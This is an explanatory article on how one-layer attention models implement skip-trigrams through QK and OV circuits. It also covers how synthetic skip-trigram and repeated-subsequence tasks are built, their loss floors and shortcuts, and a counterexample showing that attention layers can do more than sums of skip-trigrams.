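# Skip-trigram and repeated-subsequence tasks as testbeds for how attention models learn token dependencies

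## What is a skip-trigram, and how does an attention head implement one?

A skip-trigram is a pattern of three tokens in which an earlier token and the current token together predict the next one, whatever lies between the first two. It is usually written A … B → C. Skip-trigrams are common in English. If a sentence contains "keep", a few other words, and then "in", a good guess for the next word is "mind". If the last word is "at" instead, "bay" is a better guess. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) matches text against a list of such patterns that includes "prevent … from", "keep … safe" and "let … go".

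The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, which studies a neural network's learned weights to work out what the network computes. In Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argued that the simplest attention-based language models amount to a table of word-pair statistics plus several tables of skip-trigrams, and showed how to compute those tables from the weights. They adapted the name from "skip-gram", which Mikolov and colleagues used in their work on word embeddings (vectors that represent words).

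That result gave later researchers a convenient experiment. They could plant chosen skip-trigrams, or repeated runs of tokens, in otherwise random sequences, train a small model on them, and compare what the model learned with the rule known in advance. The rules an attention head can represent limit what this comparison can show.

### From tokens to a prediction

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Its vocabulary is the list of all tokens it can use. Two open models, Llama 3 and Gemma 3, have vocabularies of about 128,000 and 262,000 tokens (Serret, 2026, *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms*). In a synthetic task, the tokens are arbitrary symbols and the vocabulary can be very small.

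The model's job is next-token prediction: given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The model first computes a score for each candidate token c, its logit z_c, which can be any number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

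where k runs over the whole vocabulary. Only differences between logits matter here. Adding 5 to all of them changes nothing, while adding 1 to a single logit multiplies that token's probability, relative to every other token's, by about 2.72.

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for each position in the sequence. Elhage and colleagues call these vectors the residual stream. The vector at position i starts as the embedding of the token there, x_i = W_E t_i, where t_i is a vector with a 1 in the slot for that token and 0 everywhere else, and W_E is a learned matrix with one column per vocabulary token. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back in. After the last layer, a second learned matrix, W_U, turns the vector at each position into logits for the next token. The algebra below is simple because the stream only accumulates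 sums.

Full transformers alternate attention layers with feed-forward (MLP) layers. The feed-forward layers work on each position separately, so attention alone can carry information from one token to another. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, each adding its own output to the stream. Take one head and a current position i, the destination. The head gives a score to every position j up to and including i, the possible sources:

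s_ij = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j) / √d

The learned matrices W_Q and W_K shrink the two vectors to d numbers each, a "query" for the destination and a "key" for the source; in most of the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, d was 64. The division keeps the scores in a sensible range. As Serret explains, if the entries of the query and the key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing by √d brings it back to 1. A softmax then converts the scores into attention weights that sum to 1:

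A_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik), with k running from the first position to i

Later positions get no weight, since the model would otherwise see the token it is supposed to predict. Finally the head adds up the source vectors in proportion to these weights, passing them through two more learned matrices on the way:

h_i = W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j

Because the attention weights sum to 1, a high score for one source token reduces the weight on all the others. The objection that an attention layer can do more than any list of skip-trigrams is based on this effect.

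### The path expansion

A model with no attention layer computes its logits after token t_i as W_U W_E t_i. These logits depend only on the current token, so the best the model can do is store bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token. For instance, "Barack" makes "Obama" likely.

Now insert one attention layer, still without feed-forward layers. (Elhage and colleagues also set aside biases and layer normalization, a rescaling step; they argue that both fold into the neighbouring matrices, apart from a variable scaling factor.) The stream at position i ends up as x_i plus the output of every head. Multiply by W_U, write W_E t in place of each x, and the result is a sum:

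logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

where h labels the heads. This is the path expansion. The first term is the direct path, on which the current token's embedding goes straight to the output; it can contribute only bigram statistics. Every other term follows a route through exactly one head. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, write the same sum more compactly as

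Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ_h A^h ⊗ (W_U W_OV^h W_E)

with W_OV short for W_O W_V. Whatever stands to the left of ⊗ mixes positions (Id, the identity, mixes nothing), and whatever stands to the right transforms the vector at each position. The two sides are independent: the attention weights decide where information comes from, and a fixed matrix decides what becomes of it.

Two tables therefore describe each head, both with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The first is the OV circuit, the bracketed product W_U W_O W_V W_E. Its entry for a source token A and an out token C is the amount that full attention to A would add to the logit of C. Substituting W_E t for x in the score formula gives the second table, the QK circuit. Its entry for B and A is the attention score from destination token B to source token A.

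An attention head implements the skip-trigram A … B → C through one entry in its QK table and one in its OV table. A large QK entry for (B, A) makes B attend to an earlier A, and a large OV entry for (A, C) makes that attention raise the logit of C. Neither entry involves the tokens between A and B.

Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to justify treating the tables separately even though the attention weights depend on the input. They imagine running the model once, recording every attention weight, and running it again with those weights frozen. On the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and the OV tables alone describe that function.

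Position can affect both the QK and OV circuits, depending on how the model encodes it. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) works with a one-head model that adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so position enters both circuits. The models of Elhage and colleagues feed position only into the queries and keys. So do rotary embeddings, a widely used method that rotates queries and keys according to position. García-Castellanos and colleagues point out that, with rotary embeddings, a source token that receives a given amount of attention changes the logits in the same way from two tokens back as from two hundred. They regard this as a shortcoming and rotate the values too, after which a single OV table per head no longer suffices. When position enters only the queries and keys, the OV circuit ignores the length of the skip by construction,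 but the QK circuit does so only as far as the head ignores distance.

The tables are harder to read than to compute. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one OV table has some 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched for the largest entries and found many that simply copy earlier tokens, along with patterns such as Israel … K → nes, which produces the start of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. A QK entry is large only relative to the rest of its row, because adding 10 to every score in a destination token's row leaves its attention weights unchanged.

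Wong (2025) explains in *Paying Attention to Facts* that a head can only hold tables whose rank, roughly the number of independent rows, is no greater than the head's inner dimension d. A head with d = 64 has to build all 50,000 rows of each table by combining 64 patterns.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of "keep", "in", "at", "mind" and "bay", and a single head with tables chosen by hand. In the QK table, the score (after the division by √d) is 3 when the source token is "keep" and the destination token is "in" or "at", and 0 otherwise. In the OV table, the row for "keep" adds 3 to both "mind" and "bay", and all other entries are 0. The direct path adds 1 to "mind" and subtracts 1 from "bay" when the current token is "in", does the reverse when it is "at", and otherwise adds nothing.

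The input is "keep at in". The vocabulary is too small to include a natural filler word, so "at" fills the gap. The attention scores from the current token "in" to "keep", "at" and itself are 3, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 1 and 1, which sum to 22.09, so the attention weights are 0.909, 0.045 and 0.045. Only "keep" has nonzero entries in its OV row, so the head adds 0.909 × 3 = 2.73 to each of the logits for "mind" and "bay".

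With the direct path included, the logits are 3.73 for "mind", 1.73 for "bay" and 0 for the other three tokens. The exponentials are 41.6, 5.6 and three 1s, which sum to 50.2. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives the probabilities. The last column of the table shows the same model's predictions after "at at in", which contains no "keep" and where the head contributes nothing.

| Next token | Direct path | Head | Logit | Probability after "keep at in" | Probability after "at at in" |
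|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.0% | 16.4% |
| mind | +1 | +2.73 | 3.73 | 82.8% | 44.7% |
| bay | −1 | +2.73 | 1.73 | 11.2% | 6.0% |

An earlier "keep" raises the probability of "mind" after "in" from 44.7% to 82.8%, which is the effect of the skip-trigram keep … in → mind. But "keep" also nearly doubles the probability of "bay", even though "bay" makes no sense there.

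### Skip-trigram "bugs"

Other numbers in the "keep" row would not cure this without spoiling something else. Lower the entry for "bay", and the head stops helping with "keep … at bay". Elhage and colleagues compare a head to a function of the form

f(a, b, c) = f1(a, b) f2(a, c)

where a is the source token, b the destination token and c the out token. The first factor is the attention that b pays to a, and the second is the OV entry for a and c. No factor contains b and c together. Once "in" and "at" have both attended to "keep", the effect of "keep" on the logits is the same in either case, up to its overall strength. So a single head that raises "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

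Elhage and colleagues call such unwanted by-products "bugs" and report finding them often in the heads of their text-trained models. They suspect that the trade-off helps the model on balance. They did not measure how much the bugs increase prediction error, and they raise this as an open question.

The claim covers only what a head adds to the logits, so a model with the bug can still rank the right token first. The model in the worked example does, because its direct path prefers "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". But the direct path can't favor "mind" after "in" only when "keep" came earlier. After "in", "mind" is 7.4 times as likely as "bay" with or without an earlier "keep", because the head multiplies both by the same factor.

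A head can also supply this kind of correction by attending partly to the current token. Wong constructs a small example with facts about people. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. The input is a name followed by "born_in" or "lives_in", and one head splits its attention evenly between the two tokens. In the OV table, Bernard adds 4 to Singapore, Colin adds 4 to Malaysia, and Astrid adds nothing to either; "born_in" adds 2 to Singapore and "lives_in" adds 2 to Malaysia. The head halves the contributions from the name and the relation and adds them together, which gives the correct answer to all six questions, including the two different answers for Astrid. As long as the attention stays evenly split, no OV table could also give the correct answers for a fourth person who was born in Malaysia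 and lives in Singapore. Astrid's answers require "born_in" to favour Singapore over Malaysia more strongly than "lives_in" does, while the fourth person's answers require it to do so less strongly.

A second head removes the conflict. One head can let only "in" attend to "keep" and make "mind" more likely, while the other lets only "at" attend to "keep" and makes "bay" more likely. The bug therefore comes from storing both patterns in one head, and such sharing is unavoidable in a model with few heads and many patterns to store.

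### Three-way attention as a remedy

Another option is to change the attention mechanism itself, as Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) do with their HyperAttention module in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*. In its third-order form, the head scores pairs of tokens for each destination token, instead of single tokens. The softmax spreads attention over all the pairs, and the head's output depends on both tokens in each pair.

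In the example "keep the deadline in", a score for the combination of "in", "keep" and "the deadline" can favour "mind" without also favouring "bay". This relies on "the deadline" as an extra clue, which "keep it in" would not provide. But the definition allows a more direct fix, because one member of the pair may be the current token. The value for the pair ("keep", "in") can then point to "mind", and the value for ("keep", "at") to "bay". The result depends jointly on the source, destination and out tokens, which the factored form does not allow.

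To show that the extra flexibility helps on real text, Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained small models with one layer and one head on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a window of 256 tokens. They report perplexity, the model's average uncertainty expressed as a number of equally likely options, so lower is better. Ordinary attention reached 62.28, HyperAttention with the same number of parameters reached 51.26, and a variant with slightly more parameters reached 48.50. The gap is large for models of this size, but it doesn't show that the bugs went away, because nobody counted them and a model that can use pairs of earlier tokens has many other ways to improve its predictions. These models also contained feed-forward layers, unlike the attention-only models in which Elhage and colleagues found the bugs.

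Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, so its computation grows with the square of the sequence length L, while the computation for HyperAttention's three-way comparison grows with L³. At the end of a 256-token window, the last token scores 256 sources under ordinary attention and about 33,000 pairs under HyperAttention. With 2,048 tokens, the context length of the models in the 2021 article, the number of pairs exceeds two million. Ustaomeroglu and Qu describe a way to reorder the sums so that computation grows only in proportion to L. The reordering is exact if the softmax is left out, as it was in the runs that produced the reported perplexities. With the softmax, it is an approximation that is accurate when the entries of the queries and keys are small enough. Ustaomeroglu and Qu recommend the module as a supplement, with three-way attention in some of a layer's heads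 and ordinary attention in the rest.

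## How are the tasks built, and what does random data remove?

Both tasks begin with random sequences in which every token is equally likely at every position, regardless of the tokens before it, so nothing in the sequence helps a model predict the next token. The researcher then adds a pattern. If a trained model does better than uniform guessing, the improvement must come from that pattern or from a side effect of how the researcher added it, which can be easy to miss.

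### Planting skip-trigrams

The skip-trigram task comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), a set of short notes that the team offered as preliminary experiments, on a par with what a colleague might share at a lab meeting. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained small one-layer models on uniformly random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than chance. They used trivial embeddings, which give each token a dimension of its own, so that one can read a head's tables almost directly from its weights. They did not state the vocabulary size, the sequence length or how often the chosen patterns occurred. The numbers in this recipe are therefore only an illustration:

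1. Take a vocabulary of 64 tokens and choose ten rules of the form A … B → C, using 30 different tokens.
2. Draw the first token of a 50-token sequence uniformly at random.
3. Check whether the newest token is the B of some rule and whether that rule's A came earlier. If so, make the next token C. If not, draw the next token uniformly.
4. Repeat step 3 until the sequence is full.

The usual loss for a single prediction is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Its unit is the nat. The optimal predictor simply applies step 3. When a rule applies, it gives C a probability of 1 and its loss is zero. Otherwise it gives each token 1/64, at a cost of ln 64 = 4.16 nats. The loss floor is therefore

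(1 − f) ln 64

where f is the share of predictions to which a rule applies. That share is small. A given B is the current token less than once in 64 positions, and its A has come earlier only about 29% of the time. All ten rules together cover about 4.3% of predictions, which gives a floor of 3.98 nats. A model that has learned every rule perfectly thus beats uniform guessing by only 0.18 nats on average.

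Writing complete triples into finished random sequences changes the optimal predictor. Suppose each sequence receives one triple, chosen at random from the ten. Each rule's triple is then planted in one sequence out of ten, while A followed later by B occurs by chance about 0.23 times per sequence. C follows only about 30% of all such pairs, so a model that predicts C with certainty is overconfident. "Over-represent certain skip-trigrams" describes both this version and the earlier one, and a reader who doesn't know which one a researcher used can't calculate the loss floor.

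The worklog *Interpreting a Trigram Model* shows that models with similar average losses can differ in how many planted trigrams they learn. Its author studied a one-layer, one-head model with 75 tokens and sequences of length 50, where 95% of the data was random and 5% came from planted trigrams of three adjacent tokens. Uniform guessing gives a loss of ln 75 = 4.32 nats, and the lowest achievable average loss is 95% of that, or 4.10. The original model, which had a feed-forward layer, reached 4.157, and a version without one reached 4.176. The author saw no meaningful difference between them, but the original missed 10 of 277 planted trigrams and the version without the feed-forward layer missed 26. Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the loss only at the positions where a rule applies.

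### Planting a repeated run

A repeated-subsequence task needs no list of rules, because each sequence contains its own pattern. Again with illustrative numbers:

1. Draw a run of 25 tokens uniformly from a vocabulary of 64.
2. Draw 50 more tokens as filler and cut them at random into three stretches, any of which may be empty.
3. Put the sequence together in the order filler, run, filler, run, filler, for a total of 100 tokens.

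Here the optimal predictor must infer from the tokens so far whether a copy has begun and where the original is. One matching token is weak evidence, since matches also happen by chance. After two or three matches in a row, it can predict the next token with near certainty, until the copy ends at its 25th token and the filler resumes.

The floor follows from counting the random choices. The generator draws 75 tokens independently, at 4.16 nats each. It also picks one of 1,326 ways to cut the filler, which adds ln 1,326 = 7.2 nats for the uncertainty about where the copies lie. The total is 319 nats, or 3.19 per token. (A few sequences fit two placements equally well, which lowers the figure by a negligible amount.)

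In its simplest form, an induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In random runs, this prediction is often ambiguous because tokens repeat. A run of 25 tokens contains 300 pairs of positions, and the two tokens in each pair match with probability 1/64, so a run has about 4.7 matching pairs on average. Fewer than one run in 200 has none. If "q" occurs twice in the run, once before "c" and once before "m", then looking up "q" alone doesn't determine which comes next. Looking up the last two tokens usually does, since a run contains only 0.07 repeated pairs of neighbouring tokens on average. Repeated tokens help test whether a model matches more than one token, but they interfere with a clean test of one-token lookup.

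Drawing the run without replacement prevents collisions, where the same token appears twice within a run. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) uses 50 unique random tokens to look for induction heads in a model of text and speech. A large vocabulary also makes collisions rare. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) repeats a run of 128 random tokens once, and with its vocabulary of about 16,000 tokens, a run contains only 0.5 colliding pairs on average.

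In both cases, the random sequences tested models trained on other data. Unique tokens are riskier as training data, because a model can learn that recent tokens won't repeat. If a sequence opens with 25 unique tokens from a vocabulary of 64, the model can rule out the first 24 when predicting the 25th, which lowers its loss on that token to ln 40 = 3.69 nats without any copying.

### Copying by position

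The most serious design error is to repeat the run at a fixed distance. If a copy immediately follows 25 random tokens, the next token in the second half is always the one 24 positions before the current token. A head with access to position can then learn to copy the token 24 positions back without comparing tokens, which requires only one layer.

An experiment designed for another purpose shows how effective this shortcut can be. In *The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared transformers with probabilistic circuits, which allow exact probability calculations but route information along a tree fixed before training. Their copying data consisted of random tokens followed by an exact copy. A circuit whose tree paired each position in the first half with the position of its copy reached a loss of 3.144, against 3.018 for a transformer. The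 same kind of circuit had a loss of 6.297 when its tree paired neighbouring positions.

These figures fit sequences of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 512, with the loss averaged over all 31 predictions. Uniform guessing would then give a loss of ln 512 = 6.24 nats. The minimum expected loss would be 15/31 of that, or 3.02, because 15 of the predictions are of fresh random tokens. Zhao and colleagues describe leaving the first half out of the loss, which would make the minimum zero, so the reported averages seem to include it. On this reading, the circuit with the right tree achieved 96% of the possible reduction in loss from uniform guessing, although its routing could not depend on the tokens. A low loss on fixed-distance data is therefore not evidence of an induction head.

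Random filler mostly prevents this. In the recipe above, the distance between the start of the run and the start of its copy varies from 25 to 75 tokens, and the most common distance occurs in only 3.8% of sequences.

Tests on trained language models often keep the distance between repeats fixed. In the sequences that Fittschen and colleagues use, a head that always looked 127 places back would get a perfect score for induction. The risk is smaller for these models because training on ordinary text is unlikely to produce such a head, but testing at a second distance would rule it out.

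Skip-trigrams with a fixed gap raise the same problem. The worklog *Interpreting a Trigram Model* planted trigrams with no gap, so the first token always came directly before the second. The head's attention to the previous token was high at exactly the positions where the model gave the right third token a good probability. The head could have produced this pattern by recognising the pair of tokens, by favouring the previous position, or by doing both, and the worklog tentatively attributes it to both.

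A fixed trigger offers a different shortcut. In the induction task of *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025), a model sees a trigger followed by a target, then noise, then the trigger again, and must produce the target. The generator discards any sequence in which the trigger also occurs by accident, so the answer is unambiguous. But because the trigger is the same in every sequence, a model can learn to respond to it alone, without learning the general rule of finding an earlier copy of the current token.

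### The bigram shortcut and the masked loss

Planted skip-trigrams also create bigram statistics. In the ten-rule recipe, C follows B whenever A has come earlier, and occasionally by chance, so it follows B about 30% of the time overall. A model can learn this frequency through the direct path, which uses only the current token. That lowers its average loss after B from 4.16 to 3.52 nats, while the full rule would lower it to 2.97, so more than half of the available gain requires no attention to A. To tell whether a model has learned the full rule, a researcher needs to compare its loss after B with that of the best bigram predictor as well as uniform guessing, or check that the prediction changes when A is missing.

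Masking, or leaving some positions out of the loss, can make it easier for the model to ignore A. If the loss includes only positions where a rule applies, C always follows B at those positions, so the model can predict C from B alone. To prevent this, the loss must also include positions where B occurs without A.

In tasks with repeated runs, masking the loss removes the need to detect a repeat. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a task in which a model sees pairs of items and labels, then one of the items again, and must supply its label. Only that last prediction counts towards the loss, so the model learns to retrieve the label but never has to decide whether a repeat is under way, as it would if the runs were hidden in filler.

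Most other settings also change more than one thing at a time.

| Setting | What it helps to isolate | What else changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | Effect of accidental matches | Each rule applies less often in a larger vocabulary |
| Number of rules | How many patterns a layer can store | The loss floor |
| Frequency of a rule | Which patterns a model gives up when it can't store them all | The strength of the bigram shortcut |
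| Gap length | Whether attention depends on distance | The number of irrelevant tokens competing for attention |
| Tokens shared between rules | Conflicts inside one head's OV table | How much the current token alone reveals |
| Number of heads | Whether patterns have to share a head | The number of parameters |
| Head dimension | The limit on the rank of a head's tables | The number of parameters |
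| Positions in the loss | Retrieval, separately from detection | The penalty for false alarms |

Anthropic focused on shared tokens and called skip-trigrams OV-incoherent when they conflict, as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" do. The researchers could include more of these than the model had heads and observe how it performed. The bigram shortcut matters here too, because each destination token has its own out token.

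A head with dimension 8 may fail on a vocabulary of 64 tokens because its QK and OV tables have too low a rank, even if the rules don't conflict. Setting the head dimension equal to the vocabulary size removes the rank limit. Any errors that a single head still can't avoid come from the separation between the two tables.

### What random data removes

Uniform sampling removes differences in word frequency. A model trained on English can lower its loss early on by learning that "the" is common and "bay" is rare, but random tokens allow almost no such gain. Random data also lacks grammar and meaning, so nothing in it would lead a model to group noun embeddings together or to place "keep" near "hold".

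Random data removes correlated cues, which may be its most useful simplification. In English, other cues near "keep … in" often make "mind" more likely, such as a preceding "please" or a sentence that gives advice, so an observer can't easily tell which word led a model to predict "mind". In the ten-rule recipe, the filler tokens carry no information about C, so if the model predicts C more strongly when A is present, A must be the cause. The lowest achievable loss can also be calculated for random data. It is unknown for English, which makes it hard to say whether a language model's remaining errors come from the model or from the unpredictability of the text.

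*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) illustrates how natural text mixes causes. Its models formed induction heads earlier when they had longer contexts, whereas Zucchet and colleagues had found the opposite on a synthetic recall task. The paper attributes the difference to three effects of longer contexts in natural text: each training update covers more tokens, more word pairs repeat, and the relevant token is harder to find. The first two seem to dominate in text, while the synthetic task isolates the third more directly.

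Random sequences remove less when the model has already learned a language. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) uses repeated random tokens partly to avoid confounds from normal token statistics. But a trained model keeps its learned associations, so it will still favour "the" after "of" in a list of random words, even though this doesn't help it predict the next token.

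Researchers also disagree about which tokens are safest. *Linking In-context Learning* draws its sequences from the 100 most common English tokens, whereas *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), which includes an early version of this test, excludes both the most common and the least common ones. The 2022 paper's score for an induction head measures only where the head attends, so the model's habits affect the score less than they affect the model's predictions, though the attention may still depend on the tokens.

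### Earlier and later ways to control dependencies

Researchers used formal languages for this kind of control before interpretability work took up skip-trigrams. Mahalunkar and Kelleher (2019), in *Multi-Element Long Distance Dependencies*, generated data from strictly k-piecewise languages, which permit only certain subsequences of k symbols. The symbols in a subsequence need not be adjacent. If "ab" is forbidden, no "b" may occur anywhere after an "a", so "bbcbdd" is valid and "bbabbbcbdd" is not. A skip-trigram also allows any distance between its first two tokens, but its last two must be adjacent, and it makes a token more likely instead of ruling one out.

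To see how strongly symbols at a distance D depend on each other, Mahalunkar and Kelleher calculated their mutual information:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log [p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y))]

where x and y are symbols D places apart. The sum is zero when they are independent. It was lower with a vocabulary of 26 than with one of 4, and lower for k = 16 than for k = 2 or 4. Doubling the amount of data made little difference. Longer strings extended the dependencies to greater distances. But the measure looks only at pairs, so it can miss a dependency that appears only when three or more symbols are considered together, which is exactly the kind that larger values of k introduce.

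They also trained two language models on data with a vocabulary of four symbols. As k rose from 2 to 16, the loss of Transformer-XL, which uses attention, rose from 1.69 to 2.08 bits per symbol. The loss of AWD-LSTM, which has no attention, rose from 1.41 to 1.71. The comparison doesn't support the idea that attention helps with such dependencies. A longer forbidden subsequence usually rules out fewer choices at each step, which tends to raise the lowest achievable loss, so the increase alone doesn't show that larger k is harder to learn.

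Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, took more care to remove unwanted cues. Their sequences contained seven tokens, mostly random filler. They planted a BAA block with a token from category M, or an ABA block with a token from category N. Each letter stands for a group of 20 tokens. Both blocks contain two A tokens and one B, so a model can't tell from token counts whether a block goes with M or N.

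As a side effect, this design made M and N statistically dependent, because they never occurred together. Wang and colleagues therefore added sequences until M and N each appeared in 40% of the data and together in 16%, as independence requires (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). They also built a control language in which both categories accompanied ABA. A model trained on the main language learned to represent M and N as separate groups, but one trained on the control language did not, even after 15 times as many training steps.

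Wang and colleagues conclude that the model treats whole blocks as units. However, the balancing equalises how often tokens occur together, not how far apart they are. M stands directly before B in about a fifth of the BAA sequences, but N never can, because B sits in the middle of its block. A model that tracks pairs of tokens and the distance between them could therefore start to separate M from N without recognising any block. The control language doesn't rule this out, since it removes the difference in distance along with the difference in blocks.

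### Toy models or narrow slices of real ones?

A researcher can train a small model on artificial data or study a real language model on one narrow type of input. Chris Olah, a co-author of the skip-trigram note, discussed the two approaches online with researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that had been testing explanations of real models in the second way. Olah leaned towards training a small model.

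Olah's reason came partly from experience. In the early days of Anthropic, Olah looked at how language models do arithmetic by examining them only on arithmetic expressions, and quickly found patterns and some partial explanations. The explanations no longer held when Olah went back to the full range of training text. The components that had seemed to do arithmetic were doing other things, often as their main function. Olah described the investigation as very casual, so it's better evidence that this problem can occur than that it usually does.

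The suspected cause was superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions or components to represent separately. One component can then take part in several unrelated computations, and a narrow set of inputs may reveal only one of them. Computations in a toy model may also overlap, but a researcher can examine the model on all its training data and measure how much of its performance an explanation fails to account for. Olah thinks this makes it much clearer what is true of the toy model, but leaves open what researchers can learn from it about real models.

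A Redwood researcher mostly agreed, and suggested choosing a type of data, training a model to do well on it, and interpreting that model as the default method. The researcher's example was indirect object identification, a well-known test in which a model reads a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". After skimming somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 passages of web text, the researcher thought that this exact task was a rather marginal part of the language model's training data. The model therefore had little reason to do it especially well, and studying the task in that model might be no more informative than studying a small model trained on such sentences.

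The researcher still saw a case for studying narrow inputs. If a deployed model behaves strangely on one type of input, people will want to know why that model did so, and the answer will probably involve what it learned from other data. A toy model trained only on the narrow type can't provide that answer, because it never saw the other data and may have learned a different mechanism. Olah's anecdote and the researcher's objection therefore both concern what else a model's components do, which a narrow study ignores and a toy model can't show because its components have no other role.

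## Is a one-layer attention model just a table of skip-trigrams?

The skip-trigram task treats skip-trigrams as the natural units of what an attention layer learns. Elhage and colleagues had written that a one-layer attention-only model, once split into bigrams and skip-trigrams, holds no more "algorithmic mystery". But they noted in a footnote that a head's attention to one token depends on all the other tokens it could attend to, and they called the layer only "mostly" a generalized linear model, which is roughly one that adds up a fixed contribution from each input.

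Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research thought the footnote mattered more than the article suggested. Shlegeris had read the claim as a mathematical one, that a list of skip-trigrams could exactly replace the attention layer, and published a counterexample in 2023.

### Four strings

Suppose a model sees only these four strings, equally often, and has to predict the last letter from the first three.

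| | Second letter C | Second letter D |
|---|---|---|
| First letter A | ACQT | ADQF |
| First letter B | BCQF | BDQT |

The last letter is the exclusive-or of two conditions: it is T if the string starts with A or has D in second place, but not both. Given only one of the first two letters, T and F are equally likely, so no single skip-trigram helps predict the last letter.

A sum of skip-trigrams doesn't solve the task either. In Shlegeris's definition, each skip-trigram adds a fixed amount to the logit of each possible next token, and it may require the earlier token to be at a specific position. Let m be the logit of T minus the logit of F. The current token is always Q, so any sum of bigrams and skip-trigrams has the form

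m(x, y) = k + u(x) + v(y)

where x is the first letter, y is the second, and k is whatever Q contributes. It follows that

m(A, C) + m(B, D) = 2k + u(A) + u(B) + v(C) + v(D) = m(A, D) + m(B, C)

For the model to predict all four strings correctly, the left side must be positive, because both of its strings end in T, and the right side must be negative. The two sides are equal, so this is impossible. Adding more skip-trigrams only changes the values of k, u and v. Such a model can rank the correct letter first in at most three of the four strings, and its average loss can't go below ln 2 = 0.69 nats, the same as guessing by coin toss.

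### How two heads solve it

Shlegeris then described a one-layer model with two heads that gets all four strings right. The version below uses smaller numbers than the original. The scores are Q's entries in each head's QK table, and the effects come from that head's OV table.

| Source token | Head 1: score | Head 1: effect | Head 2: score | Head 2: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −5 | none | 5 | none |
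| B | 5 | none | −5 | none |
| C | 0 | +6 to T | 0 | +6 to F |
| D | 0 | +6 to F | 0 | +6 to T |
| Q | −5 | none | −5 | none |

When B is present, Head 1 attends to it and has almost no effect on the logits. If the string starts with A, the head attends to C or D and adds to the logit of the correct answer. Head 2 does the same with A and B swapped, and gives the opposite answers for C and D.

For "ACQ", the exponentials of the scores for A, C and Q in head 1 are 0.007, 1 and 0.007, so C gets 98.7% of the attention and the head adds 5.92 to T. In head 2, they are 148.4, 1 and 0.007, so A gets 99.3% of the attention, C gets 0.7%, and the head adds only 0.04 to F. The difference m is 5.88, which makes T about 358 times as likely as F. By the same arithmetic, m is 5.88 for "BDQ" and −5.88 for "ADQ" and "BCQ".

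This works because the softmax makes source tokens compete for attention. If a head attends to one token, no stronger competitor is present, so when head 1 attends to C, B must be absent. Head 1's OV table can therefore contain outputs suited to B's absence, even though its only input is C. Two-head models can also learn to use this competition in training. Those in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) made a prediction depend on whether a particular token was present.

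One head isn't enough for the exclusive-or. With a single head,

m = k + Σ_j exp(s_j) v_j / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where s_j is the score of token j, v_j is the amount that full attention to it would add to m, and k now stands for the direct path alone. Multiplying by the denominator, which is always positive, leaves the sign of m unchanged and gives Σ_j exp(s_j)(v_j + k). This is again a sum with one separate term per token, so the earlier proof applies and at least one string comes out wrong. A single head can still do things that no sum of skip-trigrams can. Head 1 alone gives the right answer with confidence after A and almost no answer after B, which breaks the equality in the proof.

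Shlegeris also argued that the claim still fails if longer patterns are allowed. For any fixed pattern length n, a one-layer model with enough heads and a large enough vocabulary can compute something that no sum of skip-patterns of that length can.

*Attention Mechanism, Max-Affine Partition, and Universal Approximation* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proves more broadly that a single softmax head with one linear layer before it can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences, if the inputs are bounded. In the proof, the softmax picks out the largest of many linear functions of the input. This divides the possible inputs into regions, and the value matrix assigns an output to each region. However, the linear layer can mix information from different positions before attention. The embedding in an attention-only language model handles each token separately, so the theorem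 doesn't show that a single head in such a model can approximate any such function.

### Can the rules be read off the weights?

Shlegeris also objected that even if a model implements only skip-trigrams, you can't tell which ones from its weights without knowing the data. In the two-head model, for example, searching the OV tables for large entries, as Elhage and colleagues did with their models, would turn up four skip-trigrams: C … Q → T and D … Q → F in one head, and C … Q → F and D … Q → T in the other. These four cancel out. The search would miss A and B, which determine which head produces the answer, because they have no effect in either OV table.

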